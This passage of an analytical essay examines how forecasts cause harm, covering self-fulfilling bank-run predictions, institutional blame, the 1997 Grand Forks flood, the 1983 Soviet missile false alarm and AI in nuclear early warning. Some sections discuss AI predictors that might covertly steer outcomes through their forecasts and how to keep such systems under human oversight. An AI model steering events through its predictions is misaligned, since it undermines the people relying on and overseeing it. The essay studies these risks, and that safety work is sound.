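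But the bank can fail even if the predictor has no such motive. Suppose the newspaper regularly updates its forecast to match the chance of a run that the previous forecast produced. If the first forecast is 55 percent, later forecasts fall towards 10 percent, but if it is 65 percent, they rise towards 90 percent. An error of a few points in the first forecast can therefore determine whether the bank is likely to survive, even though the newspaper is trying to be accurate with every update. This is the strongest evidence for the second interpretation, because the harm comes entirely from how people respond to the forecast.

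### Treating a forecast as an action

Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This would stop the answer from directly influencing events, but they are pessimistic about the approach, partly because other AI systems might still anticipate the answer and act on it. The newspaper has a simpler problem, since printing a forecast that assumes nobody sees it may make the forecast wrong.

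In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose to treat the release of a prediction as an intervention, an action whose effects the predictor can estimate like those of any other. The newspaper would ask how likely a run would be if it published 30 percent, and the correct answer in the bank example is 24.6 percent. Several forecasts could come true if published, but each such question has only one correct answer for a given set of data and starting assumptions, so the predictor doesn't have to choose among the forecasts.

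The choice passes to the software around the predictor, which looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = the predicted chance of a run if the newspaper publishes q

If several forecasts qualify, the software chooses among them by explicit rules that people can inspect, such as "publish the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm." In the bank example, it would publish 10 percent. If none qualifies, it can publish the forecast that comes closest.

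This is a good answer to the charge that a predictor must secretly steer the world whenever its forecasts affect it. It also makes the choice visible, so people can argue about the rule and change it. But someone still has to decide which outcome the newspaper should help bring about, and the predictor must accurately estimate how depositors will react. If it puts the tipping point at 60 percent when the true figure is 8, publishing 10 percent could start the run. Depositors may also react differently once they learn that the newspaper always prints the most reassuring forecast that would come true.

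The reply is even weaker when several forecasters publish at once, because depositors respond to all of them and the safety argument covers only one. The software also cannot always find a harmless forecast. Hubinger and colleagues point out that people may bring about an outcome they all dislike if each gains by acting on the forecast. Someone who expects a share price to fall is better off selling, even though the sales push the price down. If the only forecasts that would come true are of bad outcomes, the software can withhold its answer, but depositors used to a weekly forecast may take its absence as a warning.

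## The view that people and institutions caused the harm

A third view is that incentives, rules and decisions outside the model caused the harm. A forecast of a bank run, for example, has no effect until depositors act on it. People decided how much room to leave for error, and some of them had reasons to want the answer the model gave.

The mild version of this view is that institutions share the blame with the model. The strong version is that the model made no difference, because people would have done much the same whatever it predicted.

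### Why organisations keep inaccurate models

Organisations might keep using a model that turns out to be inaccurate because they want more from it than accuracy, according to *Building a Boundary Object* (Millo and Mackenzie, 2007). The paper traces the use of risk models on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, where traders buy and sell options, contracts whose value depends on the price of a share. Traders first used the models to work out what an option should cost. Later the exchange's institutions built the same models into their routines, for instance to calculate margin, the deposit a trader must put up against possible losses.

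The groups involved meant different things by risk. Traders worried about prices moving against them, the regulator about customers losing money through their brokers' positions, and the clearinghouse about traders failing to honour their contracts. All three could work together using one set of figures without settling these differences. Millo and Mackenzie conclude that the accuracy of the models' predictions became less important as agreement on the models grew (a related paper is titled *The usefulness of inaccurate models*).

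This explains why users had little reason to check the figures, but it doesn't show that anyone knowingly used wrong ones. A fund manager whose competitors all use one method can compare her risk with theirs, and she would lose that comparison by switching to a better method of her own. A model is most useful for comparing risk when everyone uses it, but its errors also do the most damage then.

### Models as cover for decisions

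A model can also be useful because it lets people avoid making a decision themselves. Sarewitz and Pielke (1999) argue in *Prediction in science and policy* that politicians like scientific predictions partly because they reduce political risk. A prediction can replace an argument about values, such as whose land to protect and who should pay. Politicians can also fund research into better predictions, present the funding as action, and postpone the hard choice until the results arrive. Scientists receive the funding, so neither side has much reason to end the arrangement. Sarewitz and Pielke add that powerful interests may influence a model's assumptions, citing mining on federal land and sand replacement on public beaches as examples.

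In such cases a better model may make no difference. The economist John Kay similarly thinks that controlling risk in finance depends almost entirely on competent management, good incentives and simple, robust structures.

The claim that a model served as cover is easier to make than to prove. The best evidence is what people did when they disliked the model's output. If they overrode it, or adjusted the model until the output suited them, the model did not determine the decision. Rating agencies, for example, sometimes departed from their own models before 2008, and reports on Zillow describe staff adjusting its pricing system.

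Blaming people risks blaming the wrong ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it, and that this protects the system's reputation. Elish's examples include the control-room staff at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Anyone who blames institutions therefore has to examine the people who wrote the rules and set the safety margins, not just whoever was on duty.

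### A test with two questions

Two questions help to separate the model's part in a disaster from the institution's:

1. With the same people, rules and incentives, would a correct prediction have prevented the harm?
2. With the same wrong prediction, would different rules have prevented it?

| Correct prediction prevents the harm? | Different rules prevent the harm? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
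| Yes | No | The model's error was the decisive cause |
| No | Yes | The institution was the cause, and the model was at most an excuse |
| Yes | Yes | Model and institution were joint causes |
| No | No | The cause lay elsewhere |

Without a restriction, the answer to the second question will always be yes, because in hindsight anyone can think of a rule that would have worked, such as "ignore the model on 26 September". A rule should count only if people could have adopted it with what they knew at the time, and could have followed it without doing too much harm in the years when the model was right. The answer to either question can also be partial, since a correct forecast may prevent only some of a loss.

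### The 1997 flood at Grand Forks

The Red River of the North flows between North Dakota and Minnesota into Canada, and it floods often because the land around it is so flat. Grand Forks and East Grand Forks lie on opposite banks. In 1979 both cities survived a record crest of 48.8 feet, which the National Weather Service had forecast to within about 0.2 feet.

The winter of 1996–97 brought record snow. In late February the Weather Service issued an outlook that put the coming crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet if a normal amount did. The city added three feet to the higher figure and prepared for 52 feet, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003).

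A blizzard on 5 and 6 April then dropped the equivalent of one to three inches of rain. The National Weather Service's timetable shows that it kept quoting 49 feet for another week while it waited for a new snow survey. It also removed the words "with normal precipitation", because more than the normal amount had already fallen, and this made the conditional estimate look like a plain forecast. The Weather Service issued its first true forecast, of 50 feet, on 14 April. It raised the forecast to about 52 feet on the evening of 17 April, to 53 the next morning and to 54 that night, when the levees were already failing.

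| Level of the river at East Grand Forks | Feet |
|---|---|
| Record crest of 1979 | 48.8 |
| Outlook of late February, assuming normal precipitation | 49.0 |
| First forecast after the blizzard, 14 April | 50.0 |
| Level for which the city prepared | 52.0 |
| River level when levees failed | 51.6–53.0 |
| Actual crest | 54.35 |

Water covered nearly 90 percent of the area, and fire destroyed 11 buildings downtown. Fewer than 20 of the 5,000 homes in one district escaped damage. The *Executive Summary* of the National Weather Service's assessment puts the loss at about $4 billion, including $3.6 billion in and around the two cities, and reports no deaths directly due to the flood. An early US Geological Survey report puts the region's loss at nearly $2 billion.

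Most of the forecasting error came from converting the predicted flow of water past the city into a river height. The model did this with a rating curve, a graph based on past measurements. On 14 April it predicted a flow of 110,000 cubic feet per second. The record flood of 1979 had reached only 82,000, so the software extended the curve beyond any flow measured there. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* notes that the program gave no explicit warning when it did this. A later analysis attributed 2 feet of a 3.8-foot shortfall to the river's very gentle slope, which lets water back up and reach different heights at the same flow. It attributed another 0.8 feet to bridges and 0.4 to a missed peak in the flow, and left 0.6 unexplained.

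### How people read the number

The 49-foot figure was never meant as an upper limit. Between 1980 and 1997 the river equalled or exceeded the higher outlook figure in 6 of 12 years, so that figure was roughly a median. The 11 outlooks before 1997 missed the crest by 3.2 feet on average. Most of the large misses were overestimates, by as much as 9 feet, but in 1989 the river rose 4.3 feet above the outlook.

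The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. interviewed local decision makers in May 1997, a month after the flood. *Who decides?* (Pielke 1999) examines who was responsible for what, and *El Niño Policy Issues*, a chapter of the online textbook *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, quotes the results of his interviews. Some officials had taken 47.5 and 49 feet as the two ends of a range. Others thought 49 feet was a maximum, and the *Grand Forks Herald* reported on 8 April that experts still expected "a maximum 49-foot crest". Still others took 49 feet as exact, and those who allowed for error put the error at anything from 1 to 6 feet.

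The number was also reassuring because it was only 0.2 feet above a flood that the city had already withstood. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* chapter found that this made people complacent. Repeating the number for six weeks made it seem more certain than it was.

### Applying the test to Grand Forks

If the Weather Service had forecast 54 feet on 14 April instead of 50, the city would have had about four days before the levees began to fail. Instead, the forecast rose in small steps, and crews kept adding "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to move their resources to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. With a single correct forecast, they would have had no reason to keep doing this. Residents would probably have responded too, since flood insurance sales had jumped in March after an official warned on national television of "more water than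 you've ever seen before".

A correct forecast would have prevented some of the loss, but not all of it. Some levees failed before the river reached 52 feet because water seeped through and under them, and crews probably could not have built sound levees several feet higher in four days. A correct forecast in February would have given them seven weeks, but nobody could have known then about the April blizzard.

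In the second question, the forecast is still wrong but the rules are different. The most obvious new rule would be to base the safety margin on past forecast errors. The city's three-foot margin would have been too small for one of the 11 earlier outlooks, in 1989. If a failure costs $3.6 billion and has about a one in 11 chance, the expected loss is around $330 million, which would justify some very expensive precautions. Eleven outlooks are a small sample, and most concerned much lower floods, but even a tenth of that chance would mean an expected loss of $33 million.

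Yet a margin based on past errors would have been too small. Adding the worst earlier shortfall to the outlook gives 53.3 feet, a foot below the crest. The National Research Council suggests that past errors were about 10 percent, which gives 53.9 feet, almost half a foot short. Levees raised to either height would also have had to hold.

Grand Forks would have done better with a rule that required planning for the levees to fail. The city could have chosen in advance which streets to give up and where to build a second line of defense, and emptied basements and public buildings early. Fargo, upstream, sacrificed some streets to save the rest of the city, while Grand Forks and East Grand Forks tried to save everything. The comparison is imperfect because Fargo's crest was only 2 feet above its outlook. But such a plan limits the damage from any crest that overtops the levees, and Grand Forks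 could have made one without a better forecast.

The Weather Service could also have changed its own rules. It had the record of past outlooks and could have published their errors beside the new figure. Or it could have withdrawn the 49-foot figure after the blizzard until the snow survey came in. The answer to the second question is also yes, again for part of the loss.

Either a correct forecast or better rules could have reduced the damage, because the flood did its full damage only where a low forecast was combined with a plan that depended on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct forecast would have prevented 60 percent of the loss and better rules 70 percent. The two add up to 130 percent because at least 30 percent of the loss was preventable either way. The shares of damage attributed to the model and to people therefore don't have to add up to 100 percent. *Caveant admonitus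 ("Let the forewarned beware")*, a review of the disaster, found breakdowns at every stage, from collecting data to acting on the warnings.

The strong form of the institutional view does not fit this case. Officials followed the forecast in good faith, and there is no sign that they wanted a low forecast or would have ignored a high one. The forecast served as cover only in a weaker sense. The National Research Council says city officials in effect handed their responsibility to the forecasters, and the public and elected officials later blamed the Weather Service. This is nearly the reverse of Elish's pattern, since the blame fell on the source of the prediction rather than the people who acted on it. Pielke wanted to return the responsibility to local leaders. The textbook lists among his conclusions that they should decide how much risk to run and learn to depend less on forecasts.

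### Does this view make every tool harmless?

A critic can object that this reasoning would excuse any tool, because a defender can always find a human decision between the tool and the harm and blame that decision. The same reasoning would imply that a misprinted table of steel strengths did not cause a bridge to collapse, because an engineer chose to use the table.

The objection is right about the strong form when someone asserts it before looking at the evidence. The two questions are meant to prevent that. The same engineer would have built a sound bridge with a correct table, so the misprint was a cause. The engineer also could not have followed a rule of testing every beam from scratch, so the answer to the second question may well be no. A defender of the institutional view has to accept that result and show in each case that a workable rule existed.

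The remaining, more practical claim is that changing the rules is often a cheaper way to prevent a loss than improving the model. Grand Forks partly supports this. The National Weather Service expected a better forecasting system to take years and a great deal of money, whereas a list of past errors would have fitted on a page. But it is unclear how much the list would have helped. When the Weather Service asked forecast users what they wanted, some still preferred a single best estimate. Others asked for a range but said they would use only the highest value in it, and some would accept a range only if it was about two feet wide, although the outlook had just been wrong by more than five feet.

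## The 1983 Soviet missile alarm and how close a wrong warning came to war

People could rebuild Grand Forks after a flood outlook that was more than five feet too low, but they could not have restored what a nuclear war destroyed. That makes the Soviet false alarm of September 1983 the hardest test of whether a system that only detects things can bring the world close to irreversible harm. The satellites' error is fairly well understood, but people disagree about what Soviet commanders would have done if Stanislav Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack.

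### How the satellites detected launches

Soviet ground radars could detect a missile only after it rose above their horizon, which left the country's leaders perhaps 15 minutes to respond. The military hoped to double that time with the Oko ("eye") satellites, which scanned for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust soon after launch.

The Oko satellites watched the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would appear against the black of space, while American warning satellites looked down at the Earth's whole face. Oko's method worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile, according to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day on an elongated orbit and was in a suitable position for about six hours of each day, so continuous coverage required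 at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, partly so that several could watch the same missile fields and the Sun would be unlikely to blind them all. Seven were working in September 1983, so on average fewer than two were in position at any given time.

Podvig puts the orbit's highest point at about 39,700 kilometres and its lowest at 600, while Forden and colleagues give 32,000 and 1,200. Podvig's figures are more plausible because the two heights must add up to about 40,400 kilometres for a 12-hour orbit.

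Looking at the edge of the Earth also kept out stray sunlight. Forden and colleagues believe that the sensors admitted infrared light only at a wavelength of about 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust shine brightly at these wavelengths, while the same gases in cold air absorb them. Sunlight reflected off the ground near the Earth's edge crosses a long stretch of the lower atmosphere on its way to the satellite, and the air absorbs most of it. The air also hides a missile until it has climbed at least 10 kilometres at the shorter wavelength, or 30 at the longer one. The designers gave up roughly the first minute of a missile's flight to reduce false alarms.

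This arrangement failed with high clouds because they lie above most of the absorbing air. They normally scatter sunlight in every direction, so little of it reaches any one satellite. But near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the American missile fields and a satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight straight at the satellite. In the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the Sun just as the alarm sounded. Different clouds then reflected sunlight one after another, and each reflection looked like another launch.

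The software should have rejected these reflections but could not handle them properly. The system had formally entered service in December 1982, so this was its first autumn equinox in operation. Its record gave the crews little reason to trust it. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The early satellites also carried an explosive charge that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 exploded this way.

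### The checks between an alarm and a launch

A satellite alarm had to pass through several command centres before it could lead to a launch. Podvig reconstructs the sequence from interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories.

| Stage | What the people there could do |
|---|---|
| Satellite centre | Check the equipment and the visual picture, and judge the alarm |
| Command post of the early-warning army, which also ran the radars | Add its own assessment |
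| Main command centre of the Air Defence Forces | Pass a warning to the General Staff |
| General Staff command centre | Validate the warning and contact the leadership |
| Political and military leaders | Issue a preliminary command |
| The same leaders, once they had confirmed an attack | Order a launch |

The preliminary command was the reversible stage of the response. In peacetime the Soviet launch system physically could not carry out a launch order, and this command opened the channels for transmitting one. Podvig writes that the threshold for issuing it was "not prohibitively high", because it launched nothing. But it also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the post detected nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's command centre were lost.

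This description may fit later years better than 1983. Podvig describes the leaders sending the preliminary command from portable terminals, the "nuclear suitcases", which were still under development at the time of the alarm. Forden and colleagues consider it unclear who had the authority to order a launch in 1983.

Some alarms could also reach higher command before anyone had time to assess them. The computer classified detections as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch, and it probably sent the more serious categories to the higher centres automatically. Officers at each stage could then correct an alarm but not stop it from being passed on.

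### The night of 26 September

The alarm came a few weeks after Soviet pilots shot down a Korean airliner, while NATO was preparing an exercise, Able Archer, that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for an attack. In a 1981 speech as head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, who was leading the country by 1983, made it the agency's "main objective" not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike (National Security Archive, 2018).

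Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a bunker about 70 kilometres southwest of Moscow. The fullest account is The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), based on David Hoffman's interview with him. Shortly after midnight, a red button began to pulse on Petrov's panel and the word "Start" flashed, indicating a missile launch from an American base. Petrov recalled that the crew were in shock for 15 seconds. The system then signalled more launches, five in all. Petrov held a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other while another officer shouted at him down the line to stay calm and do his job. Less than five minutes after the first alarm, he decided that the warnings were false and told his superiors so.

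Petrov described the decision as partly a guess. He had often heard that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. He had worked on the satellite system since it began in the 1970s and thought the military had rushed it into service while it was still "raw". His crew also had the satellite's visual picture, which showed no launch.

Accounts conflict on whether Petrov reported the alarm. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, and a press account posted by the National Security Archive also says he decided not to notify them. In Hoffman's version, the system had already alerted the General Staff automatically because the apparent launches came so close together, and Petrov then reported the alert as false. Podvig gives the same order of events. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*,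 a list on the website GlobalSecurity, the satellite data reached the early-warning system's command post but never produced a formal warning to the centres above it.

These versions can be reconciled. Petrov could have refused to endorse an alert that he had no power to stop, and the General Staff could have received the raw signal without a validated warning. Hoffman's version deserves the most weight because it comes directly from Petrov, although Petrov was speaking more than 15 years after the event. If it is right, Petrov helped by reporting that the alarm was false, and staying silent would have achieved little.

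Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, wrote about the period in a Russian military-history journal in 1993. Podvig relies on Votintsev for his account of the commission that investigated the alarm, found the fault in the software and reported to the defence minister. The fact that a commission investigated is good evidence that this alarm was more serious than most. One semi-official Russian history dates the episode to July 1983, probably by mistake, and adds that the minister had a stern conversation with the system's chief designer.

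Petrov recalled that his superiors praised him at first, but that investigators then asked why he had not written everything down during the alarm. He believed they wanted a scapegoat. The military ultimately neither punished nor rewarded him. His account resembles what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, except that Petrov had been right.

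### How likely was an attack, given the alarm?

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is genuine. It combines the prior, which is the probability of an attack before the alarm, with how often the system detects real attacks and how often it raises false alarms. Take again the invented detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the prior probability of an attack on a given night is p, then

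P(attack | alarm) = 0.99p / (0.99p + 0.001(1 − p))

The ground radars provide a second test. Suppose they would miss 1 percent of real attacks and never give a false alarm. If they detect nothing, the odds of an attack fall by a factor of 100.

| Chance of an attack that night, before the alarm | After the satellite alarm | After the radars also show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
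| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

The same alarm can justify almost complete disbelief or almost complete belief, depending on what its reader expected beforehand. The tension of 1983 mattered because it could raise the prior probability of an attack for the people reading the satellites' output, even though it had no effect on the satellites themselves. An officer who thinks a surprise attack nearly impossible can dismiss the alarm, whereas a leader who has spent two years looking for signs of one may find it convincing. The radar check protects against both a faulty sensor and a frightened reader, since even the most pessimistic row ends well below the probability needed to justify a nuclear launch, which would be at least a half.

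The radars could not have helped Petrov much, however. Hoffman lists the lack of radar detections among Petrov's reasons, but also explains that the radars would not detect incoming missiles until some minutes after the satellites had. If the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a missile that took 25 or 30 minutes to arrive, they should have detected nothing for at least the first ten. Petrov decided in under five, when a real attack and a false alarm would have looked the same on radar, so the 50 percent in the middle row would not have changed.

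The number of missiles was better evidence because it was available at once. Suppose 2 percent of real attacks would begin with only a handful of missiles, while half of all false alarms show a handful. Seeing a handful then cuts the odds of a real attack by a factor of 25, which lowers its probability from 50 percent to about 4 percent. If the visual picture would miss a real launch one time in five, seeing no launch there lowers the probability to below 1 percent. These calculations assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, which is doubtful for two sensors on the same satellite.

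Petrov's reasoning from the number of launches also depended on luck, because the clouds over the missile fields happened to produce only five false detections. Forden suggests that if the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have mistakenly launched its missiles. At the least, Petrov would have lost his best reason to doubt the warning. The visual picture would still have shown no launches, and radar would have shown that the alarm was false about ten minutes later, if his superiors had been willing to wait.

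### Would the Soviet Union have launched?

Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command and former American missile launch officer, judged the alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Blair thought that people throughout the Soviet system, not only Andropov and the KGB, expected an attack and were ready to retaliate very quickly. If Soviet officers had confirmed the warning, nervous leaders with a few minutes to decide might have acted on it.

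Podvig thinks a catastrophe would have been extremely unlikely whatever Petrov had reported. He argues mainly that Soviet forces did not plan to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before any warhead lands. In the late 1960s, a dispute between missile designers led the government to set up a commission on nuclear strategy. The commission considered launch on warning but recommended that the country absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever survived.

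The warning system reflected this choice. Its satellites could not see missiles launched from submarines, and its radars left gaps to the north and northwest. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) argues that the system's task was to detect a massive attack. Soviet planners were confident that enough weapons would survive a small one. According to a Soviet document that Podvig cites, they expected about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers to survive even a large attack and be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States. Leaders who expected this had little reason to fire early for fear of losing their weapons.

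Soviet officers had also handled similar errors calmly. When the simulated Chinese attack of January 1978 reached the General Staff, the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody began the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent a combat alert order to about 30 missile force command centres. Staff at one centre obeyed, but those at the others recognised the mistake and ignored the order.

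Podvig's case has weaknesses. He acknowledges that hardly any documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available, and that the Soviet Union could technically have launched on warning if its leaders had chosen to. In the early 1980s it was moving towards a posture that would let it launch missiles while an attack was still under way, which gave early warning a larger role. Forden and colleagues point out that some Western analysts believe Russian doctrine allows a launch in response to a less than massive attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls launching after an alert the riskiest scenario, because missiles arrive in 15 to 30 minutes and leaders would have to decide within a few minutes. This is a strong objection to any plan to launch on warning, but it does not show whether the Soviet Union had one.

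Other writers take positions between those of Blair and Podvig. Chatham House credits Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to the preliminary command. Hendrickx suggests in *EKS* that more senior officers might well have called off the alarm once the radars failed to confirm it.

Breaking the path to war into steps makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose Petrov had confirmed the attack. For a launch to follow, every higher centre had to believe the warning, the leaders had to issue the preliminary command, and they had to launch without waiting for explosions. A reader persuaded by Podvig might put the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones had happened, at 10, 20 and 1 percent, which gives 0.02 percent overall. A reader persuaded by Blair might choose 50, 50 and 20 percent, which gives 5 percent. The last step alone accounts for a factor of 20 in this 250-fold difference,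 so whether the alarm was a close call depends mainly on how firmly Soviet leaders would have kept to their rule of waiting.

Present evidence better supports Podvig's answer, because it draws on how the Soviet system was designed and how it treated other false alarms. But the danger isn't negligible even on his side of the calculation. If a war would have killed 100 million people, a 0.02 percent chance of war corresponds to an average of 20,000 deaths, and a 5 percent chance to 5 million.

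A false alarm from the satellites could bring nuclear war closer only because people had connected the satellites' output to nuclear forces. The same people also required confirmation that no satellite could supply before the country would respond. This safeguard had a severe drawback, since it meant accepting that nuclear weapons might explode on Soviet territory first. It gave people more time to correct a false warning, and it would have done so equally well with a much worse detector.

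### The American alarms and the Norwegian rocket

By some measures the American alarm of November 1979 was more dangerous than the Soviet one. The training software showed a realistic, massive attack, so nobody could dismiss it for being too small. Podvig explains that the United States also relied more than the Soviet Union on launch on warning to protect its land-based missiles. Missile crews in underground control centres received a preliminary warning that an attack was under way.

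Senior officers at the command posts ended the alarm by checking the raw data from the warning satellites and radars. The false display in June 1980 also showed visible signs of error. Forden writes that the number of missiles kept jumping up and down, and that different command posts sometimes showed different totals. A malfunction that produced a steady, plausible number would have been harder to spot.

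After the 1979 alarm, the Defense Department built a separate training facility so that a test tape could not enter the live computer again. This fixed that fault, but a computer chip caused the next serious alarm only seven months after the first. In a 1980 report to the Senate, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted about 150 false alarms in 18 months, roughly one every four days, that were serious enough for officers to assess whether an attack had begun. Very few led to any change in the readiness of American forces, so the officers were well practised in rejecting false alarms but had never had to recognise a real attack.

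The alarm of 25 January 1995 had a different cause, the misinterpretation of a real rocket. Russian radars detected a Black Brant XII that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of a submarine-launched American Trident missile. When the rocket's fourth stage rose into the radar's view, it had about the height and speed of a Trident during its second stage. The burnt-out third stage followed at about the distance of a Trident's discarded first stage, and the rocket shed its nose cone at a similar height.

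The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A warhead exploding there at high altitude could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Russia's satellites were monitoring those fields at the time and would have shown that no missiles had left them. But their data could not rule out further launches from submarines, which may be why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

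Accounts disagree about how far the alert went. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear suitcase to consult his military advisers, and Forden concludes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. Podvig doubts that anyone activated the suitcase during the incident. No disinterested source with knowledge of the system confirmed it, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the following day. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. Norway later changed its notification procedure, which cost far less than a better radar would have.

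| Alarm | Source of the error | Evidence against an attack | How far the response went |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979 | Simulated attack on live screens | Satellites and radars | Fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
| United States, 1980 | Faulty computer chip | Satellites, and displays that disagreed | Bomber crews started their engines |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Sunlight reflected off clouds | Visual picture and the small number of missiles | Alarm probably reached the General Staff |
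| Russia, 1995 | Research rocket that resembled a missile | Satellite view of American missile fields | Disputed, but no known preliminary command |

In every case, people had access to evidence without the original fault and enough time to check it. The tightly coupled systems that worried Perrow leave people too little time to do this.

Some less famous false alarms had ordinary causes. In July 1978 a radar near Irkutsk detected a Chinese test missile that was due to land in China, but the program issued an attack warning and took 25 seconds to correct it. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, the programmers had saved computer memory by using a simplified outline of the territory to protect, which did not match the real border. The list also includes false warnings in 2012 and 2015, when parts of the Russian system failed to work together.

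### Estimates of accidental nuclear war

Researchers have tried to use this history to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, modelled false alarms as random events that lead to war only if a series of checks fails. Their estimates of the yearly risk span more than a factor of 100, with a high end of several percent. Martin Hellman (2008), in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*, estimated a yearly risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent for a different path to war, the escalation of a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

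The ranges are wide because the most important figures are the hardest to observe. In its simplest form, the calculation is

yearly risk = serious false alarms per year × chance that leaders believe one × chance that they then launch

Suppose a serious false alarm occurs once every five years. If leaders would believe 5 percent of such alarms and launch in 10 percent of those cases, the yearly risk of a launch is 0.1 percent, or about 4 percent over 40 years. If those chances are 25 and 40 percent, the yearly risk is 2 percent and the 40-year risk is about 55 percent. Past alarms give some idea of how often false alarms occur, but they provide very little evidence of how likely leaders would be to launch after believing one, because no leader is known to have done so. The absence of war so far is compatible with both results.

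These estimates are therefore more useful for comparing precautions than for predicting a war. Halving any of the three factors halves the risk, whatever the true risk is. Better satellites reduce the first factor. A firm rule against launching on a warning reduces the third, possibly by much more, and requires no new equipment.

### AI in nuclear warning

Russia is still rebuilding its satellite warning system. It had launched six new-generation satellites by January 2026, and four of them may have been working, according to *Early warning*, a page on the Russian forces. Four are probably enough to watch all potential launch areas continuously, but reliable detection would probably take ten. Russia's published doctrine now gives warnings more prominence. Since 2020 Russia has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking it or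 its allies, and a 2024 revision refers to a massive launch of air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the purpose may be to keep opponents uncertain, and that the underlying procedure has probably not changed much.

Governments' promises about AI mostly concern the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. A month later an American law made it policy that AI should not compromise the requirement that humans act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions but that people would remain accountable for them. Late that year the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, though the United States and Russia voted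 against it.

These commitments allow AI in the earlier stages, where software sorts satellite data and estimates whether a launch has taken place. Such software could make false alarms rarer. Soviet satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground, and Forden and colleagues thought this record of clouds, reflections and other natural signals would be valuable for designing better detectors. A program trained on many years of such data might recognise a reflection that the 1983 software classified as a launch. It would still have no examples of a real nuclear attack to learn from, and could meet conditions that its training data did not include.

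A greater danger is that one AI system might interpret both the satellite and the radar data. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million, a satellite alarm raises it to 0.1 percent, using the same invented figures as before. If the radars then also report missiles, and they do so falsely only once in 1,000 times, the probability rises to about 50 percent. But if a single model interprets both sensors, and the satellite alarm biases it so strongly toward detecting missiles that it misreads an empty radar picture one time in ten, the true probability is only about 1 percent. An officer who believed the two reports were independent would estimate it 50 times too high.

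Leaving the final decision to a person would not correct this error, because that person would see two sensors in agreement. Petrov could compare the computer's output with a picture that the computer had not interpreted. A military that adopts AI for warning could preserve that kind of check by giving officers the raw signals and by analysing each sensor with a separate system, built by a different team on different data. It could also use any minutes saved by faster analysis to wait for the radars.

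## The credit models of 2008 and an error shared across a market

Before 2008, banks, investors and rating agencies treated some securities backed by home loans as almost free of risk because thousands of borrowers seemed very unlikely to default together. But the borrowers all depended on the American housing market, and when house prices fell nationwide, defaults rose almost everywhere at once. An officer who treats two sensors' reports as independent when one program interprets both makes a similar mistake, but overestimates the danger instead of underestimating it.

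The models behind these securities had no goals, so the case helps show whether errors stay independent when no common goal connects them. Bengio and colleagues assumed independent errors in their chatbot example, but one wrong number in a credit model can skew the estimates for thousands of loans in the same direction. The case also tests the institutional view, since a rating agency often departed from its own model and many bankers distrusted the formula they used.

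### From home loans to AAA securities

A lender can sell its home loans to a trust, which sells bonds called mortgage-backed securities and uses the borrowers' repayments to pay the investors who buy them. Yearly sales of mortgage-backed securities that had no guarantee from a government-sponsored company grew from just under $300 billion in 2001 to $1.2 trillion in 2006, according to *The Past as Prologue* (Heitfield, 2009). Many of the loans behind them were subprime, meaning the borrowers had weak credit records.

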